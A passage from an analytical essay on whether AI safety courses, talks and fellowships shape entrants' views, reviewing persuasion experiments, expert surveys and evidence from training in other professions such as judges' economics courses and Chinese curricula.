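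The Doomsday packet substantially changed its readers' views in one session, but whether the wording was human or mechanical made little or no difference. This counts against the idea that a course's vocabulary can persuade people of its conclusions by itself, at least over an hour. The comparison tests that idea only loosely, because Hou and colleagues tried to keep the content the same, whereas a term like "deceptive alignment" contains a theory about what a model might do. They also note that small effects of wording might build up over time.

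The Doomsday readers changed their opinions, and they also used more human terms to describe a conversation with a chatbot than they had before reading. The common-judgment and common-vocabulary hypotheses can therefore both be true of the same text, and someone who learns new words in a course may also have picked up a new opinion there.

Average effects among the public may be a poor guide to how people who choose to study AI safety respond, because anyone who signs up for a course out of fear of extinction is already unusual. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising the public, and that threats to jobs and children were the best.

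### Field's test on AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar experiment on people who already knew machine learning. (P(doom) is slang for someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Each then spent up to five minutes on one of four randomly assigned readings and rated the statements again.

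Three of the four readings were warnings. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the worry about misaligned AI, the technologist Bill Joy wrote mainly about other dangerous technologies, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth reading, a *WIRED* news story about a way to block malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

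Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *WIRED* story produced similar responses. Field thought this suggested that experts hold coherent worldviews that new arguments rarely change.

The sample was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading to the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. Hoes and Gilardi found an effect of about 0.25 points. If Russell's essay moved people by that much more than the *WIRED* story, and people's first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.8, a study of this size would miss the difference about four times in five. The result is even harder to interpret because 24 people left early, and sceptics may have been more likely to give up when they saw the reading.

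Participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change their beliefs more than the others did. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a reading changed anyone's mind. Some participants also disputed the readings. One objected that a reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and pointed out that by the same logic, transistors would eventually become impossibly small. A good facilitator could answer such an objection, which is not possible in a five-minute reading.

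### Knowing the terms and fearing the outcome

Field also asked participants how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal would give an AI system reasons to seek power and protect itself. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

Participants who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight". Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But only about a quarter of participants knew the term that well, so the 15% is roughly four people.

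Field suggested that some experts may be sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments for AI risk. If he is right, reading about AI safety makes people more concerned, and a course should do the same. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and someone who finds the first article silly is unlikely to read many more. In that case, people learn the field's terms because they are already concerned.

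A third factor might also cause both the worry and the familiarity with the term. A doctoral student who shares a house with an AI safety researcher could pick up both in conversation at home. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has a reason both to read about its dangers and to fear them. Randomly assigning readings was a chance to separate these explanations. The lack of a clear effect counts against the first explanation, that reading causes worry, but only slightly, because reading an extract for five minutes may have much less effect than years of reading.

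The correlation may also depend heavily on very few people. AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. Field carried out the study as a fellow there, with the programme's funding. His percentages are consistent with 8 safety researchers among 86 people who gave their occupation, and the safety researchers' average ratings are consistent with only 7 of them having rated the statements.

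| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
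| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Suppose that these seven people scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's five-point scale of familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that everyone else's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 and were unrelated to their concern. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.17, which is most of the correlation Field found. It would then be evidence that people in AI safety know the field's terms and worry about its subject, but not evidence about whether learning the terms makes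 an ordinary machine learning researcher more worried.

The safety researchers' answers don't seem to come simply from the standard argument either. They differed greatly from academics on whether the risks are overstated and whether people can always switch an AI off, but they were barely more likely to expect drives for self-preservation, the main prediction of instrumental convergence. About half of all participants expected such drives, although most of them hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence". If the fellowship had made people concerned mainly by teaching them this argument, we would expect a wide gap on self-preservation. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is another reason not to judge how far someone accepts a concept by how familiar they are with it.

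### An hour with an author

People at a public talk, unlike those doing a reading, can hear the speaker answer objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

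About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. The survey asked them to choose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

| Answers from the 89 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
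| Put the probability at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree that it should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |
| Mean confidence in their own estimate, out of 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up, and 6 moved down. People new to the subject were the most likely to move up. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, 9 moved up and none moved down, with an average rise of 12 points. Of the 31 who had heard a moderate amount, 12 moved up and 3 moved down. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none moved up and 2 moved down.

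Before the talk, people's estimates had little to do with how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. So the talk moved newcomers in the same direction and opened a gap between them and people who had already studied the subject. If courses work the same way, a survey at the end of an introductory course could measure beginners' views when a single presentation has influenced them most. Further study might lower some of their estimates, though two experts changing their answers is very weak evidence for that.

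There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares calculated a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, comparing the observed share of upward moves with an even split between up and down. This makes luck a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out social pressure, since people who have just spent an hour with an author may feel they ought to agree with him. The survey was anonymous, which would have reduced this pressure without removing it.

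Soares also had a stake in the result, since he wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its starting median of about 50% was far above the 5% that AI researchers gave when asked a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced.

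The comparison between newcomers and experts may make newcomers look more persuadable than they were, because Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had known before it. Someone who learned a lot from the talk might well have decided that they had known very little, while someone who learned nothing new might have felt like an expert.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, tested a much longer exposure to AI risk arguments. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction, despite incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Critics replied that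 many participants had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

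The sceptics' preparation was quite like an introductory course. They read Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, and most attended three one-hour sessions with experts, including some from DeepMind. Both groups debated on a private forum, and each participant had a call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant and the 30 hours BlueDot allows for its technical course.

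| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Here an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Three of those six gave the political response to AI as their reason. The project took place just after the release of GPT-4, when governments were starting to pay attention. Like the Harvard study, this one had no control group, so the small convergence may have had little to do with the discussions.

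If the case for AI risk were enough to persuade any careful person who spent time on it, the sceptics should have changed their views more than they did after 80 hours. But the project is weaker evidence about beginners, because its organisers picked sceptics who had given low estimates, explained them well and already defended them through a whole tournament. Each sceptic also had ten allies in the project, whereas a doubter in a discussion group of eight might have none.

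The participants did learn each other's arguments. At the end, each side listed what it judged to be the three best arguments for each position, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the lists mostly matched. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, and the commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless. The concerned participants could explain why killing everyone would be hard and why long chains of theoretical reasoning often fail. We would expect this if discussion gives people a shared vocabulary but doesn't lead them to the same judgment.

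The match wasn't perfect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned side's list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. Listing someone's arguments is an easier test than predicting what they would say about a new case.

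Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI, such as extinction or a collapse in human wellbeing, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A survey limited to catastrophe by 2100 would not have shown how much the two groups had in common.

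Participants also said which events before 2030 would change their minds about AI risk. For both groups, one of the most informative was whether their own peers changed their minds. This could mean that people defer to their group, but Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that participants would treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either way, members of a group would tend to change their minds together, so we couldn't count each change as a separate judgment.

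A commenter on the Institute's summary argued that the sceptics' resistance was evidence against the case for AI risk. In the commenter's view, an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to overcome our usual doubts about long, complicated arguments. The commenter added that people in AI safety have more reason to be biased, because their work is among the most important in history if they are right.

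That reasoning depends on how likely the sceptics were to accept a good argument. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next two years, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts about the next eighty. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in 2025. This is only one question, and underestimating AI progress in mathematics doesn't make someone wrong about extinction, but the sceptics' unchanged views are weaker evidence against the arguments than their general reputation suggests.

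Adversarial collaborations in other fields have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. By comparison, the AI forecasters' failure to converge isn't very unusual, and a study that recorded only their final probabilities would have missed this kind of learning.

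### From one sitting to a year of training

We can't estimate a course's effect by adding up the effects of its readings. If each of the 35 core readings in BlueDot's 2022 syllabus moved people as much as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did, participants' answers would pass the end of the scale within a few weeks. The second warning someone reads probably has less effect than the first, and some of the effect may be gone by the following week. Field asked participants questions straight after the reading, as did Hou and colleagues, so we can't tell from their results what participants believed a month later.

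*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which a short conversation with an AI system, tailored to a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, produced a lasting reduction in that belief. A facilitator or mentor can tailor a discussion in the same way, so it may change minds where Field's readings didn't. But those conversations corrected beliefs that the evidence clearly contradicted, and the evidence about an AI catastrophe is much less clear.

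Training also changes a person's circumstances. Ruth, the invented entrant, spends a year among people who mostly take AI risk seriously, and her friendships, references and job prospects come to depend on the field. If she begins to doubt the main arguments, she has far more to lose than a forecaster who is paid by the hour and finishes after eight weeks. Studies of training in other professions are a better guide to these pressures than an experiment that lasts an afternoon.

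A course could measure some of these influences without turning anyone away. BlueDot already puts participants in discussion groups of about eight. If it assigned participants at random, each group would start with a similar mix of opinions, and large differences between groups at the end would have to come from what happened within the groups.

Suppose that by the end, estimates of the chance of a catastrophe within a typical group have a standard deviation of 20 points. Chance alone would then give the groups' averages a standard deviation of about 7 points. A standard deviation of 12 would imply a correlation of about 0.19 between the views of any two members of the same group, because they had shared the same peers and facilitator. If the standard deviation were only 7 but the averages had all risen, the more likely causes would be the readings and the news. BlueDot could separate the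 effect of the readings from that of the news by giving half the groups a different reading list, and could ask everyone again a year later to find out which changes had lasted.

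## Studies of how training changes views in other professions

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to AI safety training and compared their views with those of people who didn't receive it. Economists have come closer by studying courses for judges, school pupils and university students, because those courses ran for years and records show who took them and when. Other researchers have followed scientists and their mentors, or observed how groups revise their estimates after seeing one another's answers. None of these settings matches a new AI safety researcher's first year, so each study's value depends on how closely it resembles that year in voluntary entry, length, career stakes and how soon people find out whether they were right.

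### Judges before and after an economics course

From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to American judges, who stayed free at a beachside hotel. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. The course lasted at least two weeks, and one early class worked six days a week, sometimes until ten at night. The lecturers included conservative and liberal economists, such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

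Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with changes among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges' decisions were already following a different trend. The organisers accepted judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s they had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign most cases at random, so trained judges weren't simply hearing different cases.

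The table gives the estimated changes in the first five or six years after attendance, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal-court opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 percentage points | 3 to 29 |
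| Conservative votes in economic cases | +30 points | 5 to 56 |
| Conservative votes in other cases | +6 points | −9 to 20 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6 points | 1 to 12 |
| Length of sentences | +20% | 0 to 43% |

Judges who took the Manne course picked up its vocabulary, and their verdicts changed too. Henry Butler, a former director, used to tell departing judges that the course shouldn't change many of their results if they were doing their job right. BlueDot and MATS also say they want to equip people to think without telling them what to conclude, but the Manne course is a reason not to treat such assurances as evidence that a course leaves conclusions unchanged.

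A judge could change how he decided cases without adopting his teachers' politics. Robert Carter, a district judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said the course had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. A judge who starts counting the costs of regulation will probably rule against regulators more often. The judges seem to have learned economic concepts more than economic methods, since their use of statistical language did not rise and may have fallen. New AI safety researchers who learned in the same way would leave with more reasons to expect a catastrophe but little more skill at testing those reasons.

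The course was also less politically balanced than the list of lecturers suggests. George Priest, who taught on it regularly, recalled that the liberal economists got topics where their politics hardly mattered. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," he wrote. When a fellowship invites seminar speakers who disagree with one another, it matters whether they speak about the topics they disagree on.

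Some of the results are less reliable than others. In most versions of the analysis, votes against the agencies were already shifting in the three years before attendance, so some judges may have signed up because their views were changing. The early trend disappeared when Ash and colleagues made small changes to the method, but they don't rule this explanation out. The 30-point rise in conservative votes is based on only 800 votes. When the analysis covers all years, the rise is 5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Ash and colleagues also found that prison sentences rose more for other crimes (8 points) than for drug crimes (5 points), and suggested this was because the judges had absorbed Friedman's case for legalising drugs. The difference between the two rises is about half its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

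An average shift of 16 points could have made the judges more or less alike, depending on where they started. Two judges who each vote against an agency half the time, independently of each other, will cast the same vote in 50% of cases. If a course raises each judge's rate to 66%, they will agree in about 55%. But if the same 16-point rise had taken them from 34% to 50%, their agreement would have fallen from about 55% to 50%. The Manne results support the part of the common-judgment hypothesis in which training moves people towards the view in the readings, but they don't show whether it also narrows the spread of views.

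Training may also make people better at their jobs, but the evidence from judges is mixed. Ash and colleagues cite Baye and Wright, who found that litigants were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. However, other judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more often.

Federal judges hold their posts for life and had years of experience before they took the course, so they had little to lose by ignoring it. Most AI safety entrants know much less about their subject and hope their teachers will help them find work. Both differences suggest entrants would be easier to influence. On the other hand, the Manne course packed a semester's teaching into a few weeks, while BlueDot's technical course takes 30 hours. Both groups chose to enroll, and a comparison among judges who attended can't show how those who stayed away would have responded.

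It is less clear whether graduates pass on what they have learned. An earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2019), reported that untrained judges used more economic language after sitting with trained ones, but the 2024 version reported little evidence of such spillovers. The effect on language faded beyond the first few years, possibly because everyone else was learning the same terms elsewhere. A survey comparing BlueDot graduates with other AI researchers could miss an early effect of the course for the same reason.

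Ash and colleagues mention two other studies of officials. Azgad-Tromer and Talley found that utility regulators who had taken a finance course set prices more in line with standard financial theory. Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about the results of policy experiments, and the mayors changed their beliefs and their policies. The mayors received evidence about what works, so we would hope to see them respond in similar ways. Most of an introductory AI safety course, by contrast, consists of arguments about events that haven't happened.

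### A compulsory textbook

Voluntary courses always leave some doubt about why people took them. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high school politics textbooks, partly to form what an official document called "a correct worldview". Nearly every province adopted them, but in different years and only for pupils just starting high school, so pupils one year ahead in the same province kept the old books.

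For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared neighbouring year groups within each province, and used provinces where the textbooks had not changed to account for other differences between year groups. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and unrestrained democracy, all in line with the government's aims.

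When students rated their trust in local government on a five-point scale, the share answering 4 was almost 12 percentage points higher under the new curriculum, an increase of more than half. This raw comparison doesn't adjust for province or year group. The most common answer was 3 under both curricula, though the share choosing it fell slightly, from about 48% to 45%. Some students gave each of the five answers under both curricula. So a shared text seems to have changed many students' views without leading them all to the same answer.

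Some of the lessons had no clear effect. Students were no more willing to protect the environment, and if anything less so, perhaps because they associated environmental protection with slower growth. Their sense of national identity was only slightly stronger, and the difference could have been due to chance. They were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their greater wariness of markets. Their political activity didn't clearly change, though the youngest students had barely had a chance to vote.

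The textbooks influenced the students even though they knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught and could find other views online. Redwood Research tells users of its AI reading list that the selection reflects one person's opinions. This disclosure is sensible, but the Chinese results suggest that readers who know about a slant may still absorb it.

This evidence applies only loosely to a six-week course for adults. The pupils had to study the books for three years, and their university places depended on an exam about the contents. An AI safety course has no such exam, though a MATS applicant asked to rank the risks may feel that there is an expected answer. Only 18.6% of Peking University's undergraduates took part in the survey, and they had all done well in the exam, so they may have absorbed more of the material than most pupils. The two settings are similar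 in that Chinese teenagers with views on democracy and BlueDot graduates with views on extinction are both unlikely to find out soon whether they are right.

The method used in these studies would transfer to AI safety better than their results. Many local AI safety groups teach from versions of BlueDot's syllabus and don't all update at once. Suppose groups at several universities switched, in different academic terms, from a reading list centred on misaligned AI to one that gave more space to concentration of power. A researcher could compare the views of each group's members before and after the switch with those of members of groups that hadn't yet switched, who would have been exposed to the same news over the same months.

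### Whether economics students learn selfishness

Economists have argued for decades about whether studying their subject makes people selfish. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), the first group of studies suggested that economists behave more selfishly than other people. Frank and colleagues acknowledged that this could be a selection effect, since selfish people may be more attracted to economics. They argued that the teaching also had an effect, because economics courses often assume that people act in their own interest.

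Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen replied in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996) that researchers should observe what economics students do outside the laboratory. They accepted that the students seemed less cooperative in what they said and in how they played laboratory games. But a student who has learned the selfish solution to a game may play it in a laboratory because it looks like the right answer, and still return a lost wallet. The same problem affects surveys of AI safety graduates, who know which answers their teachers would consider well informed.

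Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, tracked real donations by University of Washington students to two organisations, alongside the economics courses the students took. Economics majors gave less often than other students, but the courses didn't seem to be the reason. Among non-majors who took some economics, however, donations fell after the courses. One organisation campaigned on consumer and political issues and the other lobbied over tuition fees, so a student might have declined to give because she doubted the value of lobbying rather than because she had become less generous.

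If AI safety works similarly, researchers who look for a training effect only among the most committed people may miss it. MATS fellows have often held the field's main beliefs for years, so a fellowship may change their views little. An introductory course might have its largest effect on someone who takes it out of curiosity and then goes back to a job in banking. A survey of AI safety researchers would never include her, so the field's agreement would look like the result of selection alone.

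In *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996), Frank and colleagues conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They argued instead that economics training encourages the belief that people are mainly selfish, that people who believe this expect others to cheat them, and that people who expect to be cheated nearly always cheat first. Suppose a course makes no student greedier but raises the share who expect to be cheated from 30% to 50%. If 90% of those students cheat, compared with 30% of the rest, the overall rate of cheating rises from 48% to 60%.

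Something similar could happen in AI safety. An entrant who is taught that AI companies will race one another whatever anyone does may see little point in working on agreements between them. If many entrants reason this way, fewer people work on agreements, and a race becomes a little more likely. A survey of entrants' values or their estimates of the probability of catastrophe might show no change.

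The students in both disputes had much less at stake than Ruth. They were dealing with a few dollars or a laboratory game, and their careers didn't depend on being generous or selfish. The most relevant finding for a short course may be one by Ifcher and Zarghamee, which Ash and colleagues also cite. A brief economics lesson changed how people behaved in tasks such as contributing to a shared fund, though a change that appears straight after a lesson may not last.

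### Whether protégés keep to their mentor's topics

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) studied nearly 40,000 scientists and more than a million papers in fields such as biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It used databases that record who trained whom, and compared protégés with others who had similar records. Strong mentorship was associated with a two- to fourfold increase in a protégé's chance of winning a prize, joining the US National Academy of Sciences, or becoming a star in the field. The most successful protégés worked on original topics and wrote at most a small fraction of their papers with their mentors.

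This is encouraging for MATS's advice to "download but don't defer", because it suggests that someone can learn a lot from a mentor and still leave the mentor's subject. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from the business school where Uzzi works, described the valuable part of mentorship as tacit knowledge, which people pass on best face to face. A fellow might learn how her mentor chooses problems and abandons failing experiments, then use those skills to investigate a danger the mentor thinks unlikely.

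But the finding is about who succeeds, and we can learn little from it about how many protégés leave their mentor's topic. In a field of 1,000 protégés, 900 might stay with their mentor's topic and 100 might leave. If 9 of those who stay and 4 of those who leave win prizes, those who leave are four times as likely to win, but 90% of the field still works on their mentors' topics. Scientists who do original work may also have been more able to begin with, and prize committees like novelty, so a fellow who changed topic because of this study might not get the same benefit.

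Doctoral students also have more time to move away from a supervisor's views. They usually have years with the supervisor and then the rest of a career, while a MATS fellow has a few months and soon needs a reference. Scientists in older fields get more feedback, too. A chemist who rejects her mentor's theory, for example, can often run an experiment that shows which of them is right.

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 researchers, mostly in the biomedical sciences, who had trained under one mentor as graduate students and another after their doctorates. The later mentor mattered more to their success, and trainees did better when they combined ideas from both. In AI safety, this is an argument for taking a second fellowship with someone who disagrees with the first mentor.

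### Groups that see one another's answers

Entrants also learn what their peers think, sometimes before they have made up their own minds. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people to make simple estimates. When participants could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. The true answer tended to end up near the edge of the narrower range, which made the group less useful to anyone who consulted it.

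This can happen even while each person improves. For example, four fellows forecast the score that an AI system will get on a test next year, and the actual score is 50.

| | Before seeing the others' answers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 20, 40, 60, 100 | 52, 54, 56, 58 |
| Average forecast | 55 | 55 |
| Average individual error | 25 | 5 |
| Does the range include the true score? | Yes | No |

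The fellows' typical error has fallen from 25 points to 5. But a funder who asks all four now hears only estimates between 52 and 58, without the wide disagreement that would have warned them that nobody really knew. Similarly, a discussion group could correct its members' wildest guesses about AI but leave outsiders too confident in the remaining answer.

Other research suggests that seeing other people's answers can improve a group's accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes Lorenz and colleagues' result as surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that people estimated more accurately after receiving statistics or arguments from others. The paper describes a procedure in which people answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers or reasons, and then answer again. Answering privately may reduce the pressure to conform,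 but a video call with eight people and a facilitator does not.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in 2017 that social influence made groups more accurate in decentralised networks, where no one had much more influence than anyone else. They explained that people with better estimates tended to revise them less, so the group's average moved towards those estimates. Suppose the true score is 50 and four fellows forecast 50, 60, 70 and 80, an average of 65. The average stays at 65 if all four move halfway towards it, but falls to about 63 if the fellow at 50 doesn't move.

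The result can be very different if everyone listens to one person. If the other three move halfway towards the fellow who said 80, the average rises to 72.5. If they move halfway towards the one who said 50, it falls to 57.5. The same applies to a stream of fellows who all look to one mentor. It also applies to a course whose members argue as equals about a single reading list, because the readings are a central influence on all of them.

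*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) helps to reconcile these findings. Its mathematical model reproduces earlier experimental results, and in the model the effect of social influence depends on how diverse and accurate the group was initially. A programme would therefore need to know what its participants thought before they met to predict whether discussion would help. Admitting people with similar views would change what their discussions could achieve.

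These experiments differ from AI safety training in several ways. The participants had no stake in each other's approval and finished quickly, whereas Ruth sees her peers for months and may later work for one of them. The most important difference is that the experiments used questions with known answers. People who are right about such a question often have some sense that they are, and their stubbornness can help the group. Nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050, so a discussion group member who won't change their mind may be the best informed or just the most stubborn.

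## How much trained researchers agree with one another

If courses and fellowships give people similar views, people who work in AI safety should by now largely agree on its main questions. In surveys and interviews, they disagree widely about how a catastrophe would happen and how likely it is, but agree more about which research is worth doing. None of the published results compares people who took these courses and fellowships with similar people who didn't, so the results can show how much researchers agree but not why.

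### Shared terms with loose meanings

None of these surveys tested whether researchers knew the field's vocabulary, as Field did with AI experts, but some of the people who wrote them assumed they did. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020 how an AI catastrophe would come about. Two of the survey's five scenarios took their names from the two parts of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, and a third from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Each scenario came with a description, but the names would have meant little to anyone who hadn't read these works. Both works later became core readings in the 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus, so some of the vocabulary that entrants share is older than the courses.

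People can share a term and still mean different things by it. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives today.

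Two attendees who expected the same future could therefore have answered 10% and 40%. Two people can also give the same number for different outcomes. Some of the apparent disagreement about probabilities is disagreement about which outcomes count, and a course that taught everyone one definition would narrow the range of answers without changing what anyone expected to happen.

### Which research to do

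Researchers agree most about which technical work looks promising. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey by the company AE Studio of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and tend to do) and interpretability. They were less enthusiastic about practical methods for shaping current models, such as training out deception, less still about plans to have AI systems solve the alignment problem, and least about theoretical work.

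Berg and colleagues also asked respondents what they thought the community as a whole believed. Respondents predicted very well how the community ranked research priorities, but were wrong about several of its other views.

| Question | What researchers mostly thought | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive within five years? | Probably not | Probably |
| Are advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research mutually exclusive? | No | Yes |
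| Will the field make significant progress on alignment before AGI? | Fairly hopeful | Not very hopeful |

If these researchers had adopted what they took to be the majority view, their own answers would have matched their predictions of it. Many instead held views they wrongly believed were unpopular, which is evidence against wholesale deference. But when asked about "the community as a whole", they may have thought of its most prominent writers or the people who post most often. A researcher could also misjudge the community's views and still have copied her own from her supervisor.

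The mistake could also mislead newcomers. If Ruth, the hypothetical new researcher, trusts the field's judgment on when AGI will arrive, she may adopt a date that most researchers in the field reject.

Accuracy about research priorities is easier to explain, because anyone can see which projects organisations fund and which jobs they advertise. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because these fields offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. AE Studio stands to benefit from that explanation, because it pursues neglected approaches that would mostly fall into the unpopular theoretical category.

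Later, in *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) also found strong support for evaluation and monitoring. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on a five-point scale, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the areas they knew about, so each area got very few ratings.

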